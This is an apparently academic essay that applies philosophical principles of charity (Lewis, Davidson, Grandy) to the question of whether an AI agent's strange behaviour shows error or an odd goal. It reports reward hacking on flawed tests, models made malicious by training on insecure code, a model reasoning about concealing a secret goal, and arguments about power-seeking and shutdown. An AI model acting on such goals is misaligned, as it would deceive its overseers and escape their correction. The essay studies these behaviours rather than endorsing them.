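Training history is another kind of evidence that the policy leaves out. If engineers rewarded the office agent for filling empty cupboards, that is some reason to think it wants them filled. But that inference depends on an assumption about how training shapes goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider whether a language model might be driven to reduce its training loss, the error score that training lowers. They doubt that a model would have this in mind, just as animals don't think about maximizing their genetic fitness.

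### Normative assumptions and charity

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people, who judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behavior. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Probability theory shows where the gap is:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

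How strongly an agent's behavior supports the claim that it has a certain goal depends on how probable each way of pursuing that goal was before we observed the behavior. Those probabilities have to come from something other than the behavior.

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious constraints would be enough. The commenter had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than to self-harm, and argued that any theory that rates self-harm as the better choice is plainly wrong. Armstrong agreed that such constraints exclude many bad explanations, including those in his post. But he replied that many others simpler than the right one would remain, and that nobody had spelled out the constraints in enough detail to make the method work. The commenter's constraints do seem to make the theorem much less alarming, but the commenter only sketched them roughly.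 Someone would have to write out a short list to show whether it would be enough.

Researchers who infer goals in practice restrict the planner, the reward function or both. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) restricts the planner by listing possible errors in advance, such as false beliefs and inconsistency over time, and then infers goals and errors jointly. If the list is wrong, the inferences can be wrong too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far real behavior can depart from the standard models before the inferred goals go wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead treats an AI system's rewards as observed and derives limits on what the system could believe. Biologists can do something similar with animals, whose main drives they know, but Smith and colleagues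 point out that both the goals and the beliefs of language models are uncertain.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested each kind of restriction on simulated agents with built-in biases, assuming either that the agent was close to optimal or that they knew its rewards on some tasks. Learning the agent's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but they had to use a neural network as the planner, and its inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

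The principle of charity would be a normative assumption about both halves of the pair, the planner and the goal. Applying it only to the office agent's goal excludes the greedy explanation but leaves two others, in which the agent wants the office supplied but either always does its worst or follows a routine that ignores that goal. If the principle applies only to the planner, those two are excluded but the greedy explanation is possible again. The misread gauge is the only explanation left when the principle applies to both.

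Even then, a charitable interpreter has to allow for some mistakes. If the planner had to be flawless, the misread gauge would also be ruled out, and the only explanation left would be that the agent wants clips in full cupboards. An interpreter who is too generous about an agent's competence ends up attributing a bizarre goal to it. The interpreter needs evidence other than the agent's orders to decide how much error to allow, and what kind. For example, an engineer who knows that the installers wired the last three gauges backwards has good reason to consider the gauge first.

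## What charity presumes about goals, evidence and reasoning

An engineer who knows about the gauges has evidence for one particular error. Philosophers who defend charity want a more general rule about which explanations an interpreter should prefer for any agent. Such a rule might favor error over odd goals in every case, or favor only some kinds of error.

### Charity and Rationalization

Walter, a retired postman, carries a saucer of mud home from the park every evening and sits for an hour with his hands in it. His daughter wants to know why.

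Two of the six principles in Lewis's 1974 paper are relevant to her question. The other four mainly concern language. The Rationalization Principle is the familiar requirement that the beliefs and desires she attributes to Walter make his evening with the mud at least as good a bet as his alternatives. The Principle of Charity concerns how he came to have those beliefs and desires.

The version of Charity that Lewis preferred has two parts. There must be some inductive method (M), a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that would lead the daughter from her evidence to roughly her beliefs and lead Walter from his evidence to roughly his. There must also be some set of basic values (V) that would lead each of them from their beliefs to roughly their desires:

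M(her evidence) ≈ her beliefs and M(his evidence) ≈ his beliefs

V(her beliefs) ≈ her desires and V(his beliefs) ≈ his desires

Walter can therefore believe and want things that she doesn't, provided that the differences come from what he has seen and heard. If his doctor told him that mud cures arthritis, M assigns him the belief that it does. V includes a desire to be free of pain, so it also assigns him a desire for mud. She would want mud too if she had arthritis and her doctor had told her the same thing.

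The match is only rough because a person's training can change the method and the values themselves. Lewis's examples are learning to beware of hasty generalization and learning to like raw eel. Since common sense doesn't tell us exactly how training has these effects, he advised against applying the principle too strictly.

### Fit and humanity

Lewis later divided the principles of interpretation differently, and Elliott reconstructs this later view from about a dozen articles and many letters. Principles of fit connect an agent's attitudes to what its inner states typically do. Walter's inner state counts as a belief that mud cures arthritis and a desire for relief only if it would make him act suitably whatever he learned next. For example, he would have to leave the mud in the park if a medical trial convinced him that it does nothing. Principles of humanity are presumptions about which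 attitudes are reasonable for someone who has lived the agent's life.

Interpreters use humanity to choose among the assignments of beliefs and desires that pass the test of fit. It rules out the stallholder's theory about Dora, for example. It includes presumptions about an agent's basic desires and about which hypotheses the agent finds credible before seeing any evidence. It also counts against attributing thoughts that no one would naturally have, such as a basic desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. A desire to submit one particular form, with those words, on that night, seems almost as contrived.

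Elliott thinks the 1974 paper has misled many readers. Some of them treat Charity and Rationalization as independent principles, one concerned only with the evidence Karl has received and the other only with what he does. Neither principle would then cover how Karl would have acted on different evidence, which the later principle of fit requires interpreters to consider. Interpreters also have to use the facts about evidence and behavior together. Elliott discusses a hypothetical woman who is always certain that the action she is about to take is the only one open to her. Her behavior alone can never refute this description, because whatever she does is the best option she believes she has. But hardly anyone would arrive at such a belief by reasoning sensibly from the experiences of an ordinary life.

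Another misreading makes Lewis say that having a desire is nothing more than behaving in a pattern that the desire would explain. He believed that desires are real inner states that cause behavior. In Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, he adds that we identify these states by their usual role in members of an agent's kind, so Karl might want fame even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire. (It is much less clear what kind an AI system belongs to.)

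### A saucer of mud

The daughter's least charitable theory is that Walter wants mud for its own sake. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) wrote that there is no disputing about tastes, but that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". A bedrock craving is a final goal, so someone who wants mud to treat arthritis, to make pottery or to annoy his daughter doesn't have one.

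Lewis took the example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. Anscombe held that we can understand someone as wanting a thing only if that person sees some good in it. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her as adding that the person may "perhaps falsely" believe the thing has this good, but that the good itself must really be one of the many forms of good. Relief from pain is a real form of good, so Walter's desire makes sense even if mud does nothing for arthritis. If he says that he just wants mud and that there is nothing good about it, Anscombe thinks we no longer understand what he means by wanting. Her account therefore allows for many factual mistakes, but not for a final goal in which the agent sees no good.

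This seems to conflict with the orthogonality thesis, since a paperclip is hardly a better thing to crave than a saucer of mud. But Lewis is more permissive than Anscombe. He treats the limits on basic desires as presumptive, so they can be overridden, and on Elliott's account fit matters more than humanity. If a machine would pursue paperclips competently whatever it learned and in whatever circumstances, an interpretation on which it wants paperclips would fit it almost perfectly. A presumption that mostly breaks ties would give little reason to reject that interpretation. Lewis says that inner states no longer deserve names like "belief" and "desire" if they habitually violate common-sense psychology, but the machine's states would behave just as desires do, despite having a strange object.

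### The price of each kind of error

Walter's behavior could come from any of the three kinds of error, or from no error. The table shows how well each explanation fits the 1974 principles.

| Explanation | Kind of error | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| His doctor told him that mud cures arthritis | False belief from misleading evidence | Nothing |
| His hands felt better once after gardening, and he decided that mud had cured them | Faulty inference | His inductive method differs from ours |
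| He meant to pick up his saucer of modeling clay, but his hand went to the mud beside it | Slip | His action doesn't serve his desires |
| He wants mud for its own sake | None | His basic values differ from ours |

Charity in Lewis's sense clearly favors the doctor over the craving for mud. It doesn't rank the craving against the faulty inference, because each breaks a different part of the rule and Lewis doesn't say how to weigh the parts. He accepted that when nothing satisfies all the principles, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. There may then be no fact about which compromise is right.

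The later theory reduces this gap by making familiar mistakes count less against an interpretation. Elliott argues that Lewis's standard is near-enough rationality, although many philosophers have thought that he wanted interpreters to make an agent as rational as possible. Under that stricter standard, Walter's hasty conclusion about gardening would count heavily against the explanation that includes it, and the daughter might have to prefer the craving, which involves no bad reasoning. Under near-enough rationality, an interpretation that includes ordinary human mistakes can fit a person very well, because everyone knows that people overlook things and jump to conclusions. A single slip also counts for little, because a desire only has to produce its usual effects most of the time. But if Walter's hand has missed the clay every evening for a year, it is hard to see why we should still say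 that he wants clay.

However, attributing a false belief to an agent sometimes counts against an interpretation. Suppose the life agent with the clip factory believes that paperclips save lives. If it read this in a dozen forged medical journals, attributing the belief to it doesn't count against the interpretation. If it started out with that conviction, the attribution violates the principle of humanity, because people don't find the idea credible before seeing evidence. Interpreting the agent as well-intentioned then only moves the oddity from its goals to its beliefs.

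In everyday life, people may rank the explanations in a different order. In *Lovers of the Good*, Kauppinen (2006) describes how he would make sense of an acquaintance, Jonathan, who thinks that George W. Bush is doing a great job. He would first suppose that Jonathan has some facts wrong, perhaps about the threat from Saddam Hussein. If Jonathan had his facts right, Kauppinen would ascribe dubious values to him, such as caring only about Americans. He would call Jonathan irrational only as a last resort. If Kauppinen is typical, people look first for a false belief, then for a bad value, and only then for a failure of reasoning. He also avoids ascribing beliefs that would make Jonathan a lunatic or values that would make him a monster, so the dubious values he considers are ones that many people hold. His account doesn't suggest that he would ascribe a strange desire, such as a craving for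 mud, before considering bad logic.

### What an agent fails to want

Lewis wrote that common sense limits which basic desires people can "have or lack", so a person can be strange for lacking a desire as well as for having one. Suppose Walter wants his mud only for his arthritis, but digs it out of a bed where schoolchildren have planted sunflowers. He may have made an error and not noticed the seedlings. Or he may have seen them, and the children watching, and not cared at all. His goal would then be ordinary, but his daughter would have more reason to worry about him than if he had a harmless craving for mud.

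Indifference to harm is therefore odd even in an agent with no bizarre aim. The paperclip maximizer is odd in both ways, since it wants paperclips and wants nothing else. Its indifference makes it dangerous. A woman who wanted paperclips for their own sake but also cared about other people in the usual way would be eccentric but not dangerous.

An explanation that gives an AI system an ordinary goal may therefore be less charitable than it looks. If an agent knew that finishing its task would hurt someone and didn't care, "it only wanted to finish the task" describes an indifference that most people would find alarming in a colleague. The explanation is charitable only if the agent didn't realize what harm it would do, or cared about the harm but weighed it badly. Lewis doesn't say how much concern an agent must have. People vary widely in how much they care about strangers, and caring rather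 little is common enough to be intelligible.

### Davidson and Grandy

Donald Davidson wanted the interpreter to find a person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards. He thought we can't understand other people unless we count them right about most things. Walter can still be wrong about arthritis if he is right that mud is wet, that he has two hands and that the park closes at dusk. He can also have one peculiar desire among many sensible ones, so Davidson's rule alone gives the daughter no clear reason to infer a single false belief rather than a single odd goal. Davidson later said the aim was the right sort of agreement rather than as much agreement as possible, which is more flexible but doesn't favor either explanation.

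The philosopher Colin McGinn attacked Davidson's argument in 1977. According to *Rationality and Charity* (Thagard and Nisbett, 1983), Davidson thought that an interpreter must assume that most of a person's beliefs are true to begin working out what they are, and McGinn replied that the interpreter can begin by observing which objects the person interacts with. Walter looks at the mud and puts his hands in it, so he presumably has beliefs about mud, whether or not they are true. Davidson's later work suggests an answer, since he came to hold that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever normally causes it. If so, McGinn's method will itself turn up mostly true beliefs. This answer works well for Walter's belief that there is mud in the saucer, but it doesn't help with his beliefs about what mud is good for, which we need to know to explain his behavior.

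Richard Grandy proposed his own principle of humanity in 1973, before Lewis used the word. Grandy wanted the relations between a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings to come out as much like our own as possible. In his example, a guest at a party says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The guest can see a man holding a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man is not a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher out in the garden. An interpreter who wanted the guest to be right would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. Grandy would say that the guest is wrong about the man in front of him, as anyone in his place would be.

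Of the three philosophers, Grandy gives the daughter the best reason to look for a mistake. She might herself trust a doctor or conclude too much from one good afternoon, but she would never want mud for its own sake. However, his principle favors only errors that people recognize from their own lives, and a mistake that no human would make could be just as foreign as a craving for mud.

### Two jobs for charity

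Walter's daughter assumes that there is already a fact about why he wants mud. To discover it, she needs evidential charity, a prior about hidden facts. She treats reasonable explanations as more probable before she investigates, but she may turn out to be wrong. Constitutive charity, by contrast, helps determine what the facts are. If it is correct, the requirement that Walter's goals make him a reasonable person partly fixes what those goals are, and an interpretation that violates this requirement badly enough is false for that reason.

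Davidson and Lewis held constitutive views. For Davidson, having a belief is closely tied to what a competent interpreter would ascribe. Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are whatever inner states come close enough to playing the roles that folk psychology describes. Folk psychology is the everyday theory people use to understand each other, and Lewis thought it includes a presumption of reasonableness. Grandy's argument is closer to the evidential kind. He pointed out that we predict what others will do largely by imagining ourselves in their position, which works only if they resemble us. Other philosophers reject the constitutive view and hold that someone could be wildly irrational and still have beliefs.

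The two jobs differ in what the interpreter already knows. Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts and still needs charity to work out what Karl wants. Walter's daughter does not know whether he would give up the mud if a second doctor contradicted the first. One of her theories predicts that he would and another that he wouldn't. She can't use constitutive charity to decide which to expect, so until she finds out, she has to rely on her experience of her father and of people in general. Once she knows, she can choose between the theories mostly by how well they fit the answer. If two theories agreed about everything Walter would do and everything that happens in his brain, no experience could support one over the other, and she could choose between them only by using constitutive charity.

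An investigator who says that an AI model was probably mistaken is making an evidential claim, so Lewis's definition of desire can't support it. But Lewis thought that folk psychology also makes an empirical claim, which is more useful here. The claim is that nearly every human being has beliefs and desires that more or less fit the theory, and Lewis considered it so well confirmed that we take it for granted.

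### Evidence of bad reasoning

Thagard and Nisbett argue that psychologists should study people to find out how rational they are, and that a strong principle of charity hinders this. They distinguish five versions of the principle, ranging from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never concluding that they are. They defend the middle version, which allows interpreters to call people irrational only if they have an empirically supported account of what those people are doing instead of following the rules of reasoning.

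They describe several experiments in which people reasoned badly. Many subjects thought that an unusual proportion of male births was no more likely at a hospital with 15 births a day than at one with 45, although small samples vary more. Others thought worse of welfare recipients in general after reading about one particularly squalid case, and their opinions fell just as far when the experimenters had told them that the case was highly unusual.

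Defenders of charity have replied that people may have a sound underlying competence and reason correctly unless something interferes, just as native speakers know their grammar but sometimes stumble over a sentence. Thagard and Nisbett doubt the comparison. Nearly everyone acquires the grammar of a first language, but students without statistical training vary widely in how well they handle everyday problems about chance, and training improves their performance. A theory that needs a new interference to explain each mistake is also no longer simple.

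This criticism damages Davidson's view much more than Lewis's. Lewis expected the theory of an ordinary person to include muddle and double-think, so the hospital births result doesn't count against his view. But the experiments weaken the general presumption that people reason well, which a charitable interpreter would otherwise have to rely on. They also make the charitable explanation of Walter's behavior more credible, because they show that people readily draw large conclusions from a single vivid case.

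Thagard and Nisbett concede that the case for charity is stronger when people make choices, because an interpreter can nearly always find some belief or desire that justifies an action. But they also see a danger in this. When subjects in experiments bet badly, critics say that the subjects were really maximizing their amusement or self-esteem. That may be true, but Thagard and Nisbett want independent evidence for it. They add that assuming full rationality can make us less kind, because if we think people never reason badly, we will conclude that those who injure us meant to.

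Their middle position is a sensible rule for investigators. Under it, Walter's daughter could conclude that he is confused only if she could say what he confused with what and had some evidence that he reasons that way. Thagard and Nisbett wrote only about irrationality, but an interpreter could reasonably ask for the same kind of support before ascribing an odd goal.

### Ascribing one's own values

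Charity can also mislead an interpreter about what someone values. Kauppinen discusses experiments by Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder in which people read about a man called George. In one version, George grew up in a racist culture and believes he should favor his own race, but feels guilty when he does. In the other, he believes he should treat all races equally, but feels guilty when he helps other people at the expense of his own race. Although the conflict has the same structure in both versions, readers on average said that the George with racist beliefs really valued equality and denied that the George with egalitarian beliefs really valued discrimination.

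Knobe and Roedder concluded that the ordinary concept of valuing has a moral component, so whether something is good affects whether a person counts as valuing it. Kauppinen thinks charity explains the result without changing the concept. Readers fill in the rest of George's mind so that he makes sense and is as decent as possible. They see guilt about racism as the beginning of a change of heart, rather like Huckleberry Finn's inability to hand over the escaped slave Jim, and guilt about fairness as a malfunction. Kauppinen suggests testing this by asking readers what else they assume about George, such as whether he feels bad when he sees someone of any race in pain.

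In another experiment, participants read a story about Susan, who was raised religious but became an atheist in college. She now believes that premarital sex is acceptable but still feels guilty about wanting it. Members of a Mormon Bible study group tended to say that she valued abstaining, while people in a Manhattan park tended to say that she didn't. Both groups had read the same story, so the difference came from the readers. On either Kauppinen's explanation or Knobe and Roedder's, interpreters who find that an agent shares their values should check how much of that finding came from the agent rather than from themselves.

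Kauppinen nevertheless thinks the presumption is usually safe. Almost anyone you meet will know that it is wrong to kick a man lying on the ground, because normal people have natural sympathy and the kind of experience that teaches such things. These facts about human beings are good reasons to expect decent values in a stranger, but an interpreter would need other reasons to expect them in a language model.

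## Whether the presumption carries over from humans to AI systems

Walter's daughter has never met anyone who craved mud for its own sake, which is a large part of her case that her father doesn't. Lewis came to think that interpreters should likewise understand Karl through others of his kind. If Karl is human, they should find the scheme that makes the best sense of human beings in general and apply it to him, even if it fits him rather badly. Anyone interpreting an AI system has to decide what to use in place of human beings in general.

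### The defective calculator

Lewis draws a comparison with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, being in a certain hardware state amounts to having a certain number in register 17, because of what that state does in the machine. If a factory defect keeps the state from having its usual effects in one calculator, someone who examined only that calculator would have no reason to connect the state with the number. Lewis says that when the defective calculator is in that state, the number is still in the register, because that is what the state amounts to in 58Cs generally.

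This reasoning works only if defects are exceptions. In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott explains that folk psychology, as Lewis understood it, describes what is normal in a population and predicts that a few members will differ. A paralyzed man who doesn't flinch can still be in pain, because he is in the state that makes most people flinch. Elliott objects that relabeling one person's inner states barely changes the statistics of a huge population, so an interpretation that is right about everyone else and absurdly wrong about this person would fit about as well as the correct one. He thinks Lewis's followers should fix this detail and keep the theory.

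In an earlier essay about pain, Lewis named four conditions that help make a population the right one for interpreting an individual: the population is our own, the individual belongs to it, the individual is not exceptional in it, and it is a natural kind such as a species. All four favor humanity in Karl's case, but they conflict for a language model. People invented words like "want" and "believe" to describe people, but no language model is biologically a person. Although a model belongs to a population of similar models, that population is a product line rather than a species.

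### What kind of thing is a language model?

One candidate is the architecture, the basic design of the network. Most language models use a design called the transformer. But engineers can train networks of the same design to write poems or to forecast the weather, and what each one does depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two transformers with different training generally don't store information in the same way, as two 58Cs do, so an investigator can't read one by looking up the same state in the other. Knowing that a system is a transformer tells an investigator little about its goals, just as knowing that Karl has a nervous system tells them little about his.

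Copies of a single model are much more like the calculators, because they all run on the same weights. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts Lewis's problem to computers, where the task is to infer a system's beliefs and goals from its algorithm, internal states and surroundings. It distinguishes standing attitudes, which a network would hold in its weights, from attitudes active at a given moment. A sleeping Parisian, for example, still believes that Paris is in France. If this is right, copies of a model share their standing goals and differ in which ones a situation activates. An investigator trying to understand the Philadelphia tip could therefore test Claude Haiku 4.5 on a thousand other web forms.

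This is good evidence about the model, but it can't replace the evidence Walter's daughter gets from other people. Almost none of them crave mud, and because they are separate cases from Walter, that makes it unlikely that he does. If training gave one copy of a model an odd goal, it gave every copy the same goal, so a second copy doesn't provide a separate case.

The successive versions in a company's model family provide slightly more independent cases. But a company may change its data and rewards between versions, so a good record for one version is only moderate evidence about the next.

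The remaining candidate for the model's kind is the people whose writing it learned from. Companies first train a network to predict text, then train it to answer users as a helpful assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that the network learns from the text to simulate many characters, and that the later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, a user is dealing with something like a character in a story. Readers can ask what Hamlet wants without believing that the printed text has desires, and investigators could ask what the Assistant wants in the same way. The Assistant's kind would then be people as they appear in writing, including murderers and swindlers, along with fictional characters such as homicidal robots.

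Anthropic, which employs Marks, Lindsey and Olah, doesn't officially place its models in any familiar category. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes sophisticated models as "a genuinely novel kind of entity" in its document on Claude's intended character, and asks Claude not to see itself as a science fiction robot or a digital human.

Lewis anticipated that an individual's kind might be unclear. He thought that if different kinds lead to conflicting interpretations, the individual's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. We could then ascribe only the attitudes on which the interpretations agree or, "more daringly", the attitudes from all of the interpretations. Elliott thinks a theory like Lewis's can comfortably accept a population of strange nonhuman creatures whose mental states are mostly indeterminate.

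An investigator who wants to know whether correcting a model will change what it does can use whichever comparison predicts that best, without settling what kind the model really belongs to. She can even use one comparison for the model's goals and another for its errors. For example, human writing may be a good guide to a language model's likely goals but a poor one to its likely errors.

### Human goals and inhuman errors

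The text that language models learn from describes many people who want money, love and a quiet life, and very few who want something as strange as a saucer of mud. Developers then openly assign the models tasks and reward them for success. Both stages of training give us reason to expect ordinary goals, even if we aren't inclined to interpret the models charitably.

Some evidence suggests that the human material matters. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues also cite studies of models' internal activity. In one, researchers made GPT-4o behave badly through further training and found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behavior. The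 same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

AI systems can make errors that people would not. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) defines a "strange error" as a mistake that people would find radically wrong and that results from changes to the input that they would not notice or would think irrelevant. In one example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and an image classifier labeled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Classifiers make similar mistakes about unaltered photographs. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think this happens because people and networks arrange the possible answers differently. A person who isn't sure about an elephant might guess a hippopotamus, whereas a network might have "hippopotamus" as its second-best guess for a cube.

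Language models have made odd mistakes, such as writing that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues think these mistakes usually reflect the limits of the network rather than a peculiar character. They compare the network to an author who believes water boils at 50°C, and who might therefore have a character say something false about water even while intending him to be well informed. They therefore expect an AI assistant to have humanlike intentions, but not always to carry them out as a human would.

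If they are right, the presumption of error is in one respect stronger for AI systems than for people. If a man regularly mistook cubes for hippopotamuses, we would wonder whether he was ill or joking, but such errors are normal for a classifier. However, an engineer who presumes error relies on the poor record of machines, while a charitable interpreter of people relies on their good sense. The engineer's presumption also gives less guidance. Grandy told interpreters to look for the mistakes they would make themselves, which are easy to imagine and check. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that we can usually leave the nature of human errors unstated because we are prone to the same ones, and that machines don't share this background.

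An investigator could attribute almost anything an AI system does to "some strange machine error." For that to explain the behavior, the investigator would have to say which things the system confused, as Thagard and Nisbett demanded for people, and show that it also confuses them elsewhere.

Intuitions about human motives can also lead readers to see a strange goal where there may be none. Researchers once started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it, with a sentence about taking care not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and went on to consider how to keep this hidden. In a person's diary, the same words would suggest a real secret goal. But the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal themselves, and Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged a goal of making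 paperclips. They think the network was choosing a plausible secret for an AI character, and making paperclips is a familiar goal for such characters in stories about AI.

### Goals that nobody chose

Kauppinen's reasons for expecting decency from strangers were facts about human beings. A language model was trained on a great deal of text about sympathy, but it has no childhood, no body that can be hurt and no ancestors who needed one another's help. It may still have acquired something that functions like sympathy, but an interpreter would have to find out whether it has.

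Training can also produce tendencies that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an innocuous case in which mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. To train the model for this personality, OpenAI had scored its answers for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets that the investigators audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem.

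OpenAI gave these rewards only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company had also used some of the model's own outputs to train later models, which probably reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the investigators found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool.

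OpenAI's account describes a verbal tic, and nothing in it suggests that the models had goblins as a final goal. A model with that goal might steer conversations towards folklore or look for ways around the new instruction. But the tic, which nobody chose, spread well beyond the setting in which the company rewarded it, and it is reasonable to worry that a goal could do the same.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a more general reason for the worry. Suppose developers train a coding agent by rewarding it for each test its program passes, and some of the tests contain mistakes. An agent that wants to pass tests will earn more reward than one that wants to write correct code, because the second will fail the mistaken tests. Training will therefore tend to strengthen the goal of passing tests at the expense of the one the developers intended. This goal is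 unintended but not very odd, since some students have it too.

The same work discusses other factors that could make one goal more probable than another. Models tend to stay close to what they learned from human text, partly because they never try many of the tricks that training would have rewarded. Developers can also make the intended goals very prominent. Other considerations favor goals that a network can represent simply, or habits that it can carry out quickly without much planning. A great many long-term goals, such as making paperclips, would also give an agent a reason to behave well in training so that it could pursue them later. Nobody knows how to quantify these considerations, and they don't all favor the same kind of goal.

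Good behavior during training doesn't settle the matter either. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that different motives can produce nearly identical behavior in training but radically different results afterwards.

Human text can be a source of bad goals. When researchers trained language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is probably malicious, so this training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. Malice is still a goal that people understand. If language models resemble the people in their training text, we have more reason to expect their goals to be intelligible than to expect them to be good.

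### Why possible goals are not probable ones

The orthogonality thesis seems to support a much higher estimate of how likely an AI is to have odd goals. Most conceivable goals are pointless by human standards, so one might expect most intelligent machines to have pointless ones.

Even if most possible goals are odd, it doesn't follow that AI systems will often have odd goals. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but nearly all the mail Walter delivered over forty years was legible, because the people who wrote it didn't choose letters at random. Similarly, how often AI systems have odd goals depends on how the systems are produced, which the thesis doesn't address.

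Defenders of the orthogonality thesis agree that it leaves open how hard it is to create an AI with any particular goal. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point after repeating Yudkowsky's argument about paperclips with a mind that wants tiny titanium cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect odd goals, but for a separate reason. They think the only preferences current training methods make especially easy to instill are complex, weird and unintended ones. An argument about training is at least the right kind of argument for setting prior odds, but the evidence from language models so far seems to support the claim that these preferences are unintended better than the claim that they are weird.

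### How far known cases fall short of catastrophe

People who worry about AI often argue that power would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so agents with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For the argument to work, he says, a wide range of agents would have to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

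Thorstad finds that the known examples of unintended goals fall far short of it. In one, engineers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. A third agent, trained where trees were plentiful, kept chopping as fast as it could in new places and deforested them. He notes that many of these systems were very simple, and argues that systems with broader training should misunderstand their goals less often and less badly.

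He also asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumors in order to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weaker evidence, because the mind that wants titanium cubes could also pass a written ethics exam, as *Orthogonality* observes, and a model loses nothing by answering correctly in a chat.

Thorstad's examples suggest that catastrophic goals are rare or absent so far. But one of the examples is an agent that hoards keys that open nothing, which is about as pointless as collecting paperclips. Like a better-known agent that engineers trained to collect coins, it shows that training can produce something very like an odd goal in a simple system. So even if catastrophic goals are unlikely, that gives an interpreter choosing between error and odd goals no reason to think odd goals equally unlikely.

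Thorstad also criticizes attempts to estimate a frequency by counting. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that most ways of shuffling the values an agent places on different states favor keeping options open over shutting down. In a simple version, an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose one of nine other outcomes, and it values all ten differently. Shutdown has the highest value in only one shuffle in ten.

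Thorstad replies that nobody produces agents by shuffling. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and adding these options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He then imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can do things like count sheep. By the same method, most agents would now choose to enter the network and count sheep. He argues that if this seems absurd, the original count shouldn't alarm us either.

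On the other side, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the claim about power contains an element of truth. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a randomly generated utility function that favors no outcome in advance, and shows that several kinds of power are useful on that assumption. He also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless we already know something about its goals. He argues that the claim becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of obtaining absolute or nearly absolute power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that for many open-ended goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible rather than just ten, massive power would be better than a moderate amount.

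Thorstad seems right that we can learn little about systems that people train on purpose by counting possible goals. Tarsney uses randomly chosen goals to describe what to expect of an agent we know nothing about, and we know something about language models. But the opposing arguments don't need odd goals to be common, because the consequences could be very bad if even a few capable agents had open-ended goals. This affects how much an odd goal would matter, but not how likely it is.

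### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the office agent is still ordering paperclips for a full cupboard. An engineer thinks it either reads the gauge backwards or wants clips in full cupboards for their own sake. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

The engineer starts with prior odds of 99 to 1 in favor of error. She then tells the agent that the gauge is reversed and watches what it does. She thinks the probability that it will carry on as before is 0.02 if it was making an error and 0.9 if it has the odd goal. The next morning it orders more clips.

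To update her odds, she multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result was under error divided by how probable it was under the odd goal:

99/1 × 0.02/0.9 = 2.2

The odds are now 2.2 to 1, so her credence in error is 2.2/3.2, or about 69%. Error is still the more likely explanation, even though the agent did what the other explanation predicted, because she began so confident that it was error. If she runs a second, independent test with the same probabilities and the agent carries on again, the odds fall to 2.2 × 0.02/0.9, or about 0.05 to 1, and her credence in error falls to about 5%.

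Someone with different prior odds would draw different conclusions from the same mornings:

| Prior odds for error | Credence in error after one test | After two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 69% | 5% |
| 9 to 1 | 17% | 0.4% |
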